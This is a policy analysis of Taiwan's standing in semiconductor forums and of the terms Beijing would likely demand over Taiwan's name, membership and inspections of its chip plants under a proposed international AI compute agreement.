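In 1998 the Council invited the associations of Taiwan and China together to become associate members from 1999. The main condition, according to Semiconductor Digest's *WSC opens membership to Taiwan and China* (1998), was that each side formally commit to ending its tariffs on chips. Taiwan's association joined, but for several years China's did not.

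During that period the Taiwanese association used its own name. It appears as the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association in the Japanese versions of two annual statements, *第8回「世界半導体会議（WSC）」共同声明* (World Semiconductor Council, 2004) and *第9回「世界半導体会議（WSC）」共同声明* (World Semiconductor Council, 2005). The names in the chip forums' documents changed as follows.

| Document | Name used for Taiwan or its association | Chinese side in the group |
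|---|---|---|
| Council statements, 2004 and 2005 | Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association | No |
| Chip tariff agreement, 2005 | Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu | No |
| Summary of the governments' meeting, 2014 | Chinese Taipei | Yes |
| Council statements, 2025 and 2026 | SIA in Chinese Taipei | Yes |

China's association had been negotiating with the Council since 2001. *Group set to join world council* (Liu, 2006), a China Daily article, reported that the two signed a memorandum in Beijing on 15 June 2006 inviting the association to apply. The association's chairman, Yu Zhongyu, expected the Chinese government to ratify the accession "very soon". An industry group therefore needed Beijing's consent to join a private council. The article does not mention Taiwan.

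Trade disputes caused part of the delay. China taxed imported chips at 17% but limited the effective rate for its own manufacturers to 3%. The Council and the American industry association complained about this in 2003, and China scrapped the policy in 2004. Yet in May 2006 an official of the American association, Anne Craib, told Tech Monitor that the two sides were still trying to resolve "outstanding issues". She would not describe them, but said they required Beijing's cooperation because the Council sends its recommendations directly to governments.

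Taiwan's name is most likely one of those issues. Craib discussed chip tariffs freely in the same interview, so she had little reason to be discreet about another trade dispute. The name change also fits what happened at the World Organisation for Animal Health, which renamed Taiwan when the PRC joined in 2007. But this evidence is circumstantial, since no document shows Beijing demanding the new name, and the change could have come at any time between 2005 and 2014. The Council amended its founding agreement on 19 May 2005, but its statement of the same day still used the old name.

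Taiwan's companies may have had to accept the name for China to join, but they lost nothing practical by doing so. They kept their seat, still chaired their own delegation and still took their turn as hosts, including for the Council's 2014 meeting in Taipei.

### Officials in the same room

The Council sends its recommendations to the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS), where trade officials from the same six places discuss them each year. According to the US Trade Representative's web page *Semiconductors*, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission founded the meeting, and "Chinese Taipei and China" later endorsed its joint statement and became the fifth and sixth parties. Taiwan joined in 1999 and China in 2006, according to *參加第19屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (經濟部國際貿易局, 2018), an official trip report by Taiwan's Bureau of Foreign Trade. Beijing was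 thus willing to join a group of governments that Taiwan had entered seven years earlier.

The slash in "Governments/Authorities", part of the meeting's name, probably made it easier for Beijing to accept Taiwan's participation. TANC's *Joint Statement Concerning Semiconductors*, an entry on a US government trade site, gives the full title of the founding text. That title lists the European Commission first, then the "Governments/Authorities" of the United States, Japan, Korea, Chinese Taipei and China. Since the Commission is listed separately, "authorities" seems to be there for Taipei. But the title does not specify which of the five are authorities, so Beijing and Taipei can each read it as they like. In Chinese, Taiwan's Bureau of Foreign Trade calls the event the "intergovernmental semiconductor meeting".

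Taiwan sends officials as well as executives. The bureau's chief secretary led the delegation to the 2018 meeting in Chiba, Japan, with colleagues from the economics ministry, the science ministry and a government investment fund. By then the DPP had been in office for two years and WHO had stopped inviting Taiwan to its Assembly, but Taiwan still took part in this meeting.

China does not always attend the Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors. The *Chairman's Summary* (2014) lists delegations from both China and Chinese Taipei at Fukuoka. The 2015 meeting, in San Francisco, went ahead without China. Its *Chairman's Summary* (2015) lists Chinese Taipei and four other delegations, and gives no reason for China's absence. A dispute over Taiwan is an unlikely explanation, because Ma was still president and the industry council had met in Hangzhou that May.

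Much of the agenda would be useful to a compute agreement. Members compare government subsidies and work on consistent customs codes for chips. They also promised in 2014 to have their customs and police agencies share information about counterfeits. A chip register would depend on the same agencies and codes. But these are pledges to cooperate, and the summaries describe no procedure for dealing with a member that ignores them.

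Taiwan also loses its equal standing when the meeting relies on outside bodies. The 2015 summary welcomed cooperation among the world's five largest patent offices, which include China's but not Taiwan's. It also suggested that members' patent offices send quality statistics to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency in which Taiwan has no seat.

### Two binding agreements on chip tariffs

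Taiwan helped write a binding international agreement on chips in 2005, which arose from a dispute over packaging. Manufacturers had begun to put two or more pieces of silicon into one package, and customs officials held that these products did not qualify for duty-free treatment because they were no longer single chips. South Korea charged an 8% duty on them before the agreement, Craib told Tech Monitor.

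The first sentence of the Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS) *Agreement on Duty-Free Treatment of Multi-Chip Integrated Circuits (MCPs)* (2005) names the five members GAMS then had, including Taiwan under its full WTO name. They agreed on the text in Seoul in September 2005, and it took effect in April 2006. Each party had to cut its duties on these chips to zero and submit a list of the customs headings under which it classified them. Any party could ask another to correct an incomplete list. Acceptance by four of the five members was enough to start setting a date for entry into force, and any other WTO member could join afterwards.

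The text contains no disclaimer about sovereignty and probably did not need one, because it gives WTO terms their meaning in the WTO agreement, which already allows for customs territories. The European Community, which has never recognised Taiwan, approved the agreement in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 December 2005* (2005), citing its ordinary treaty powers over trade. The Community's officials in Brussels also kept the original and received the parties' formal acceptances.

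This agreement is closer in subject to a compute agreement than most of Taiwan's others. But China had not yet joined GAMS, so the drafters did not have to satisfy Beijing. The obligations were also light, because a government can stop charging a tariff at its own border without letting anyone into a factory.

China and Taiwan both participate in the WTO's Information Technology Agreement, which abolishes tariffs on computers, chips and similar products. Taiwan was an original participant in December 1996, as a customs territory still applying to join the WTO, and China entered in 2003. Beijing had insisted on joining the WTO before Taiwan but accepted the reverse order in this agreement, as it later did in GAMS.

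Participants expanded the agreement in July 2015 to include newer kinds of chips. At a later GAMS meeting, members welcomed all members' implementation of the expansion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Agreement on Regional Support Guidelines Headlines Meeting of Global Semiconductor Industry, Governments*. China and Taiwan have therefore both accepted binding commitments on chips under the same agreement.

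The way participants make those commitments suits Beijing because China and Taiwan don't have to exchange promises or sign a document together. Each participant enters zero tariffs in its own WTO schedule, the list of duties it promises not to exceed, and applies them to goods from every WTO member. This method works well when each side can carry out its part alone, and other governments can check the tariffs by looking at what importers pay. It would be harder to use for limits on chip production, because a government's declaration would not be enough to show that it was keeping them.

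### Pax Silica, and Taiwan as a guest

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, from chips to computing infrastructure, among governments it trusts. One of the group's aims is to reduce dependence on China, which is not a member and so has no vote on Taiwan's participation. Yet Taiwan, which makes most of the chips the group wants to protect, has not signed the founding declaration.

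The State Department left Taiwan off its first list of participants and guests. A fact sheet on the group's website then listed Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD as having made "guest contributions". The Taipei Times reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, confirmed that Taiwan had accepted an invitation and had "contributed a great deal to the meeting".

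Helberg said Washington left Taiwan out to avoid duplicating its existing talks with Taipei in the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue. According to Yeh's report for the Central News Agency, he said Washington also wanted room for "sensitive conversations" between the two. Helberg expected several new members to join early in 2026.

The next month, American and Taiwanese representatives signed a separate joint statement in which Taiwan endorsed the principles of the Pax Silica declaration, according to the Taipei Times. Taiwan thus endorsed the principles without its name appearing beside those of the other governments. Beijing and Taipei entered APEC in a similar way, each through its own memorandum with South Korea.

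Taiwan was still a "non-signatory participant" at the group's second summit on 25 June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). It sent its deputy minister for digital affairs, Isabel Hou. Taiwan could therefore attend openly and at a fairly high level, which it cannot do at the UN. A State Department spokesperson praised Taiwan's factories for "fueling the AI revolution".

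By then the argument about duplication had become hard to accept. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had already signed, even though each has its own technology talks with Washington. The European Union, which had also begun as a guest, signed that week, along with Germany, the Netherlands and others.

Taiwan's diplomatic status is a more plausible reason, although Helberg did not give it. The group had grown from eight signatories to 24 members (Tao 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*), and nearly all of them recognise Beijing. Some may have hesitated to sign alongside Taiwan, or Washington may have wanted to spare them the decision. Either way, governments outside Beijing's control seem to have applied a version of its rule on Taiwan themselves, even though the European Commission describes the declaration as a political statement that is not legally binding.

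Beijing's public complaint has been about the group's economic effects. Tao's article in the state-run Global Times quotes Chinese experts who warned that Europe would become dependent on American technology and that excluding China from supply chains would raise costs, but it does not mention Taiwan's attendance. One article is thin evidence of official policy, but it fits Beijing's priorities, because a group built to avoid Chinese suppliers damages China's industry, while Taiwan attending as a guest without signing does not challenge Beijing's claim to the island.

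The summit also introduced PaxPass, a system to verify cargo, assess its risks with AI and speed trusted shipments through customs. The United States has committed $50 million to it. If it works, PaxPass could perform some functions of a chip register, at least for shipments between friendly countries. It would be of limited use for AI hardware unless it covered Taiwan's exports, so the fact that Taiwan has not signed may matter less in customs practice than in the group's official documents.

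### The organisation Beijing founded

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most recent evidence of how Beijing designs an international body. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

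The ministry refers throughout to "countries" and does not mention economies, customs territories or any other category that Taiwan could use. If the organisation admits only states, Beijing's existing position rules out Taiwan's membership. If it copies the sponsorship rule of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, Taipei could enter only through Beijing, an arrangement Taipei refused at the bank.

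The choice of Shanghai for the headquarters is another obstacle, because every year Beijing would have the same powers over visas and invitations that it had as APEC's host in 2026.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the organization's founding and told the accompanying conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table". UN lawyers consider Taiwan part of China, which already has a seat, so on their view this principle does not entitle the island to one of its own.

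Beijing links WAICO to a doctrine of "digital sovereignty". Stanciuc traces the doctrine through a position paper that China took to a UN meeting on digital security in July. In it, China argues that countries should respect one another's digital sovereignty and choose their own paths in developing technology. The paper is addressed to states and is not about Taiwan. But Beijing claims sovereignty over the island, so it could cite the doctrine against an arrangement that let foreign inspectors into Taiwanese chip plants at Taipei's invitation alone. Beijing has not made that argument about the IAEA's inspectors.

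WAICO has no power over chips so far, and Taiwan loses little by staying outside. The larger risk is that AI rules develop in two rival groups, neither of which has Taiwan as a full member. Stanciuc reports that by August Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both groups. Kazakhstan had signed up to WAICO and was due to join Pax Silica.

### The UN's AI bodies and the talks between Washington and Beijing

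The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The other is a yearly dialogue on AI governance for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, with its first sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

Taiwan may find it no easier to place experts on a panel of individuals than to join an assembly of states. WHO's staff rules kept Taiwanese experts off its advisory panels. The UN General Assembly appoints the AI panel's members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, so Beijing has a vote on every name. Access to the dialogue is a more basic problem, because it meets in the two cities where UN guards have turned away visitors with Taiwanese passports.

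The United States and China have also begun to address AI safety bilaterally, through a channel they opened in September 2026 and in talks on "minimum guardrails" in November. Taiwan is in neither. This format suits Beijing because the two governments can make promises about their own laboratories and models without deciding what to call a third participant or where to seat it.

That advantage would disappear if the two governments tried to limit the supply of advanced chips. Beijing could make promises about factories on the mainland, and Washington could restrict American designs and tools, but only Taipei could admit inspectors to Taiwan's plants. Beijing and Washington could leave Taiwan's part to a separate arrangement between Washington and Taipei, as the United States did with nuclear safeguards and with the Pax Silica principles. Beijing would then have to rely on inspections negotiated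 by its main rival, on territory it regards as its own, and would want some way to check the results.

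## What Beijing would probably demand in a compute agreement

Beijing does not appear to have said publicly what place it would accept for Taiwan in an agreement on AI chips, so anyone predicting its demands has to infer them from how it has behaved in other regimes.

Beijing's most relevant statements concern export controls. In June 2026 media reported that Taipei might criminalise unauthorised exports of AI chips to the mainland. Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused the DPP of seeking American support for a "secessionist agenda", according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). In November another spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, complained that tighter controls would obstruct normal business, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S.* (2026).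 Both criticised the DPP's motives and complained of harm to industry, but neither denied, in these reports, that Taipei could regulate chip exports at all. This is slight evidence that Beijing can tolerate Taipei administering rules on chips.

Technical research offers little help in predicting what Beijing would demand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility and leaves "sovereignty frictions" aside.

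### Four ways to build the agreement

A treaty open only to states would suit Beijing best, because Taiwan could not be a party. Beijing seems to have chosen the same form for its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Its foreign ministry was still inviting "more countries" to join in October 2026, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

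Even a treaty among states would need Taiwan's plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would promise not to use their most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs. Each chip could have a unique digital ID. The manufacturer might add it physically during production, which for most advanced chips would take place in Taiwan.

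A second possibility is an agreement with the US and China at its core, with Taiwan following the rules under a separate arrangement. This would fit the way Washington and Beijing already talk about AI. They held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they agreed on a further round during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

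A pact among "economies" or "authorities" would give Taiwan a full seat. Beijing has accepted such seats in trade and fisheries, but never in an arms-control body. It might well regard an agreement to limit AI chips as a security treaty and insist that only states can be parties.

The last design is a group of supplier governments without Beijing, much like Pax Silica. Beijing would have no vote, but it would object. Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson declared China's opposition to "camp-based confrontation" on AI in August 2026. Beijing would probably also press members individually. *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), by the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China, describes Beijing pressing other countries to adopt its preferred language on Taiwan. A supplier group could count most advanced chips as they left the factory,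 but it could not inspect plants or data centres on the mainland, so it would be a control on China rather than an agreement with it.

Beijing's terms matter most in the US-China core and the pact among economies, because both need its signature and Taiwan's cooperation.

### A draft treaty with Taiwan outside it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft of a US-China agreement, with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval for runs above 10^22. Parties would move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Monitors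 would track new chips from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and the PRC. The Council would act by consensus and appoint the head of a Technical Body, which would run the inspections. Either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary that Taiwan "complicates our agreement concept". They suggest that Taiwan stay outside the agreement but declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspections. These could be routine or "challenge" inspections, held at short notice when someone suspects a violation. They base this proposal on the nuclear inspection arrangement among Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA.

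This would meet Beijing's firmest condition, since Taiwan would not sign as a state. However, the nuclear comparison is weaker than Scher and colleagues suggest. They say Taiwan adheres to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having signed it, but the ROC ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the UN. Taiwan is therefore still following rules it accepted as a widely recognised state, and it has made no such earlier commitment on AI chips.

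Other articles of the draft would also cause problems if Taiwan were outside the treaty. Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and the means to make them. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party, or to any entity outside a party's territory. They would need the Technical Body's authorisation even to sell equipment for less advanced chips. Read literally, these rules would cut TSMC off from the foreign machines its plants depend on.

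Taiwan could avoid the embargo if the agreement treated it as a party or as part of a party's territory. Beijing would reject party status if it implied statehood, and Taipei would reject being treated as part of the PRC. So the agreement would need a separate clause giving a non-party that follows its rules the same access to equipment as a party.

Even that clause would leave Beijing with a great deal of power. The draft requires the Council's consensus for sales of chipmaking equipment between parties, so Beijing could veto the sale of any new machine to a Taiwanese plant. The Council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips. It may invite other parties into its discussions, but Taiwan would be an outside adherent, not a party, so it could not count on being heard about limits on its own industry.

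The draft's enforcement article would worry Taipei even more. It lets parties use cyber operations or military force, as a last resort, to stop a party or non-party from developing superintelligence. The other parties promise not to treat such an action as provocative if it is measured. The article prohibits annexation and the use of such an action as a pretext for acquiring territory, but Beijing already considers Taiwan its territory and could argue that these limits do not apply there. Taipei could hardly accept the agreement without a clause ruling out the use of force against its plants.

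Scher and colleagues' text is illustrative and leaves many details to annexes. A well-drafted annex on Taiwan could fix most of these problems, but Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate it.

### Beijing's likely terms, clause by clause

The ratings below rest on how firmly Beijing has held to each condition in the past. They assume an agreement that Beijing joins.

| Clause | Likely demand | Closest precedent | Rating | Confidence |
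|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's name | "Taiwan, China" | "Chinese Taipei" in APEC | Non-negotiable that the name not suggest a state; exact wording tradable | High |
| Who may be a party | States only | Fishing entities in the Pacific tuna commission | Non-negotiable that Taiwan not join as a state; a ban on non-state members tradable | High on statehood, low on non-state membership |
| Territorial scope | China's territory includes Taiwan | Separate IAEA agreements for Taiwan and the PRC | Non-negotiable that no text place Taiwan outside China; express inclusion tradable | Medium |
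| Approval | Consent to Taiwan's entry and later activities | Terms settled once, at entry, in the WTO | Consent at entry non-negotiable; repeated consent tradable | Medium |
| Order of entry | PRC first | Taiwan first in the Information Technology Agreement | Tradable | High |
| Voting and offices | None for Taiwan | Taiwan votes in the WTO but not in the IAEA | Non-negotiable for a governing council; tradable for a wider assembly | Low |
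| Lists of facilities | Taiwan's plants under China's heading | The IAEA's "And Taiwan, China" footnote | Tradable | Medium |
| Secretariat documents | UN terminology | WHO's staff instructions | Tradable outside the UN system | Medium |
| Rank of delegates | No president or foreign minister | APEC | Non-negotiable for the president; otherwise tradable | High |
| Withdrawal | No sovereign right of exit for Taiwan | No close precedent | Of little concern, apart from the wording | Low |

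Beijing would probably first ask for Taiwan to be named "Taiwan, China" and then settle for "Chinese Taipei", as it has in most bodies where Taiwan has a seat. Agreeing on the Chinese text would be harder, because each side translates "Chinese Taipei" differently. Drafters could avoid the choice by using Taiwan's full WTO name, "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", which Beijing has tolerated since 2002. A customs territory is also a sensible unit for an agreement that counts chips at the border.

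**Parties.** Beijing would block any text that let Taiwan join as a state. It is much less clear whether it would accept Taiwan as a non-state member. Taiwan's participation in the Pacific tuna commission is an encouraging precedent because the commission's members accept binding rules and inspections, but tuna, unlike compute, has no military use. Beijing would probably prefer that Taiwan take on the agreement's obligations without becoming a member.

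**Territory.** Arms-control treaties usually bind each party within its own territory or jurisdiction, and Scher and colleagues use similar wording. Beijing could not sign a text that excluded Taiwan from China's territory, and Taipei could not adhere to a text that included it. The agreement could instead apply to "the facilities listed in the annex" without specifying whose territory they are on.

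**Approval.** Beijing would have to agree to Taiwan's role before it signed, so its signature would supply the consent it insists on. It would probably also ask to approve Taiwan's experts or renew Taiwan's participation each year, as it does at WHO. Washington should be able to get Beijing to drop this demand, because neither power could rely on inspections that might lapse. The outcome would depend a lot on whether the secretariat belongs to a new body or to a UN agency, whose lawyers already regard Taiwan as a province of China.

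The **order of entry** should be the easiest clause to settle. In a US-China core, the PRC would join before Taiwan anyway, and in a pact among economies, all members could sign on the same day.

**Votes and offices.** A compute agreement would resemble both the WTO, where Taiwan votes, and the IAEA, where it does not. Beijing might accept Taiwan's vote in a large assembly that passed budgets and technical standards. It would almost certainly refuse Taiwan a seat on a small council with a veto, where Taiwan would sit as its equal. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council's members alone can amend the treaty, so the vote of a party outside the Council would count for little.

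**Facility lists.** Beijing would want Taiwan's plants listed under China, which would make the register look like official support for its claim to Taiwan. Taipei would object for the same reason. The register needs to identify buildings, not countries, so the secretariat could number the sites in the order it receives their declarations.

Beijing might ask for a private memorandum on terminology like the one it signed with WHO in 2005. Publishing the naming rules as an annex would be safer, because staff could not quietly reinterpret them.

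**Rank.** Beijing would not accept Taiwan's president as a delegate, as it has kept Taiwan's presidents away from every APEC summit. Taipei could give way on the rank of its other delegates without losing much, because engineers and export-control officials would do most of the work.

**Withdrawal.** The draft lets a party leave "in exercising its national sovereignty" if extraordinary events threaten its country's supreme interests. Beijing could not accept that phrase in a clause that applied to Taiwan, but it would have little reason to oppose a plain right to leave after a year's notice. Taipei would object because the draft requires a state that withdraws to hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, so Taiwan could leave only by giving up its most important industry.

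Beijing would also keep its right to leave. The draft ties withdrawal to events related to the agreement's subject, and Beijing might claim that a change in Taiwan's legal status qualified because so many of the chips come from Taiwan.

### An inspection in Hsinchu

TSMC's Fab 20, in Hsinchu, specialises in 2-nanometre chips, according to an article by Bernard and Feith on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Suppose an agreement like the draft is in force, Taiwan has adhered from outside, and the Technical Body wants to check whether the plant is making more AI chips than it has declared.

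*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes how inspectors would check such a plant's real capacity against its declaration, confirm that the chips contained any agreed security features, and look for unauthorised production or sales. They would use cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. Much of this requires skilled people to be inside the plant often.

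*Who consents.* For a challenge inspection, the draft requires "the nation in which the site is present" to grant access within 24 hours. Beijing would hold that the nation is China, but it has no power to admit inspectors to a site in Taiwan. Taipei does, but it would be acting as "the nation", which Beijing could not accept in writing. The dispute over that word would block the inspection. The draft could instead assign the duty to "the authorities that license the facility", which describes Taipei's role without addressing its status.

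Two other rules in the draft would cause trouble. The party under inspection helps to approve the inspectors, but Taiwan would be an outside adherent, not a party, so that right might pass to Beijing or to nobody. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. If Hsinchu counted as Chinese territory, each challenge inspection there would leave one fewer for the mainland. Washington would object to that as strongly as Taipei. The annex would need to give Taiwan its own quota and its own right to object to inspectors.

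Scher and colleagues want the United States and the PRC each to verify compliance independently. Taipei would be extremely reluctant to let PRC inspectors into its most advanced chip plant, because they could learn about manufacturing as well as compliance. Beijing would be just as reluctant to rely on American inspectors. The obvious compromise is a team of inspectors from other countries, employed by the Technical Body and acceptable to both Beijing and Taipei.

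Beijing might still want evidence it could check for itself. Tamper-proof cameras and seals could help, since its engineers could examine the equipment before installation. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide and has more than 23,000 seals in place, according to agency figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

The inspectors' travel papers would matter too. An entry document that called Taiwan a province would repeat the dispute that kept Taiwan away from Cameroon, and Beijing could not accept a PRC inspector travelling on a visa from the "Republic of China". A letter from the Technical Body could serve as the entry document instead, as APEC's invitation did for Taiwan's labour minister in Nanjing.

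Beijing would ask that the report give the site's location as "Hsinchu, Taiwan, China", while Taipei would want "Hsinchu, Taiwan". The report could give only the site's number and the city, much as WHO had its staff put only the city on letters to Taiwanese experts.

The draft requires the Technical Body to give the United States and the PRC everything it collects, unfiltered. For TSMC's Fab 20, that could include output, defect rates and customers' orders, and many of those customers are American. Neither Taipei nor Washington would agree to send Beijing that information. But Beijing would not limit its own chips based on a one-line assurance from Hsinchu.

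The raw data could stay sealed at the plant, while Beijing, Washington and Taipei all received the same short finding with the number of AI chips made, the number shipped, and any discrepancy. If Beijing disputed the finding, specialists both sides accepted could examine the sealed records on site.

Beijing might also ask the Technical Body to send the report to Taipei through the Chinese mission, as WHO does with invitations to Taiwanese experts. Taipei would refuse, and the plant's managers would have to wait for a reply. If the Technical Body instead addressed the report to the authorities that license the plant, Beijing would lose only the symbolism of passing it on, since it would already have its own copy as a Council member.

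### Objections to these predictions

Beijing might insist on speaking for Taiwan. If the agreement started with the US and China, Beijing would be a founder with a veto and would not have to make concessions to join. If the agreement copied the sponsorship rule of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, Taiwan would need Beijing's signature to put its own plants under inspection.

That possibility is the main reason for the low confidence on non-state membership, but the demand would be risky for Beijing in a compute agreement, because a government that claims responsibility for a plant has to answer for what happens there. If Taipei turned inspectors away from Hsinchu, Washington could accuse Beijing of a violation and ask for penalties against it. The bank's sponsorship rule carries no comparable risk. Beijing would probably do better to claim Taiwan in a general statement and let someone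 else take responsibility for the plants.

Beijing's interest in Taiwan's chip plants might soften its terms further. If an agreement limited mainland factories but left out Taiwan's, American companies could go on buying from TSMC without limit. Beijing also wants access to Taiwan's chips now, while Taipei is considering tighter controls on sales to the mainland. Under the draft, AI chip sales between parties would normally be approved, but this would cover Taiwan's chips only if the agreement treated Taiwan as a party for trade purposes. Beijing thus has a commercial reason to accept the kind of clause it would otherwise resist on sovereignty grounds.

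Beijing's need to have Taiwan covered seems more likely to make it tolerate vague wording than accept Taiwan as an equal. It benefited from nuclear inspections in Taiwan for decades without changing its legal position, because Washington had arranged them. It might expect Washington to bring Taiwan's chip plants into a compute agreement too, and concede nothing in return. Beijing's dependence on Taiwan may also shrink. Xinhua puts the mainland's computing capacity for AI at 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, up 146% in a year.

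Drafters might try to bypass governments by placing the duties on companies. TSMC could agree to inspections as a condition of buying chipmaking machines, and report its sales to a private registry. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and storage of chip components. Beijing would probably object less to a contract with a private company, because the contract would not have to refer to Taiwan by any name.

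Company contracts would work fairly well for records but poorly for enforcement. A company cannot issue visas, prosecute smugglers or compel a competitor to take part. TSMC would also need Taipei's permission to show foreigners its most sensitive technology. Contracts could therefore reduce the number of promises Taipei had to make in its own name, but some would remain.

Taipei may be the more difficult side, since it already insists on equal treatment in APEC. Before the Shenzhen summit, presidential spokesperson Karen Kuo said that no member should use "unilateral political conditions" to affect how others take part, AsiaOne reported. A treaty that gave Beijing a say in how many chips Taiwan could make would be far from equal treatment.

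Taipei would also have strategic reasons to refuse. Bernard and Feith warn against treating Taiwan as one more item to negotiate between Washington and Beijing, and a council of those two with power over TSMC would look much like that. But Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and on foreign suppliers for chipmaking machines, so it might find it hard to keep refusing outright. It accepted nuclear inspections without getting a vote, but the nuclear programme was never the core of its economy, so Taipei would probably ask for much more this time.

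### Where the two sides' minimum terms overlap

Beijing would probably insist, at a minimum, that Taiwan not join as a state, that no text contradict Beijing's claim to the island, and that Beijing have a say before Taiwan joins. Taipei would probably insist at least that no document it accepts describe Taiwan as part of the PRC, that its own officials decide who enters its plants, and that its participation not depend on Beijing's continued goodwill. These conditions conflict less than the two governments' public positions do, because each side mostly wants to keep certain words out of the text.

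The most likely common ground is a separate annex or agreement for Taiwan's plants. Taipei's licensing authorities would sign it with the Technical Body, possibly with the United States as a third party, as in the nuclear case. It would use the WTO name or "Chinese Taipei", identify plants by number, and state that its terms have no implications for sovereignty. Beijing would approve the arrangement once, by signing the main treaty. If Beijing wanted one-China language, the chair of the negotiations could read it out in a statement, as the GATT chairman did in 1992, and Taipei would not have to sign it.

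The annex would also have to survive a change of government in Taipei or a quarrel with Beijing. It could last as long as the main agreement, with no yearly renewal. If Beijing forced the Technical Body out of Taiwan, American inspectors could take over, under a provision like the one in the 2013 nuclear agreement between Washington and Taipei. Beijing would then lose access to the findings, which should discourage it from trying.

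A pact among economies would be harder to agree on. Taipei would prefer it because it would bring a seat and a vote, and Beijing has accepted Taiwan's membership as an economy elsewhere. But Beijing would have to accept it in a security agreement for the first time, probably for a DPP government it refuses to talk to. It might agree if the pact looked like a trade agreement, with commitments on customs codes, chip registers and export licences, and if the limits on AI training stayed in a separate US-China treaty.

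No wording would settle who controls Taiwan's output. Beijing would want a say in any limit on the world's largest source of advanced chips, and Taipei could not let Beijing decide how much TSMC may produce or which machines it may buy. The negotiators could write a production formula into the treaty, so that no council had to vote on it, and let plants that passed inspection replace equipment without further approval. Taipei would at least know the limits before agreeing to them. But Beijing would be giving up a veto over Taiwan's most valuable industry, and no precedent shows what it would want in return.
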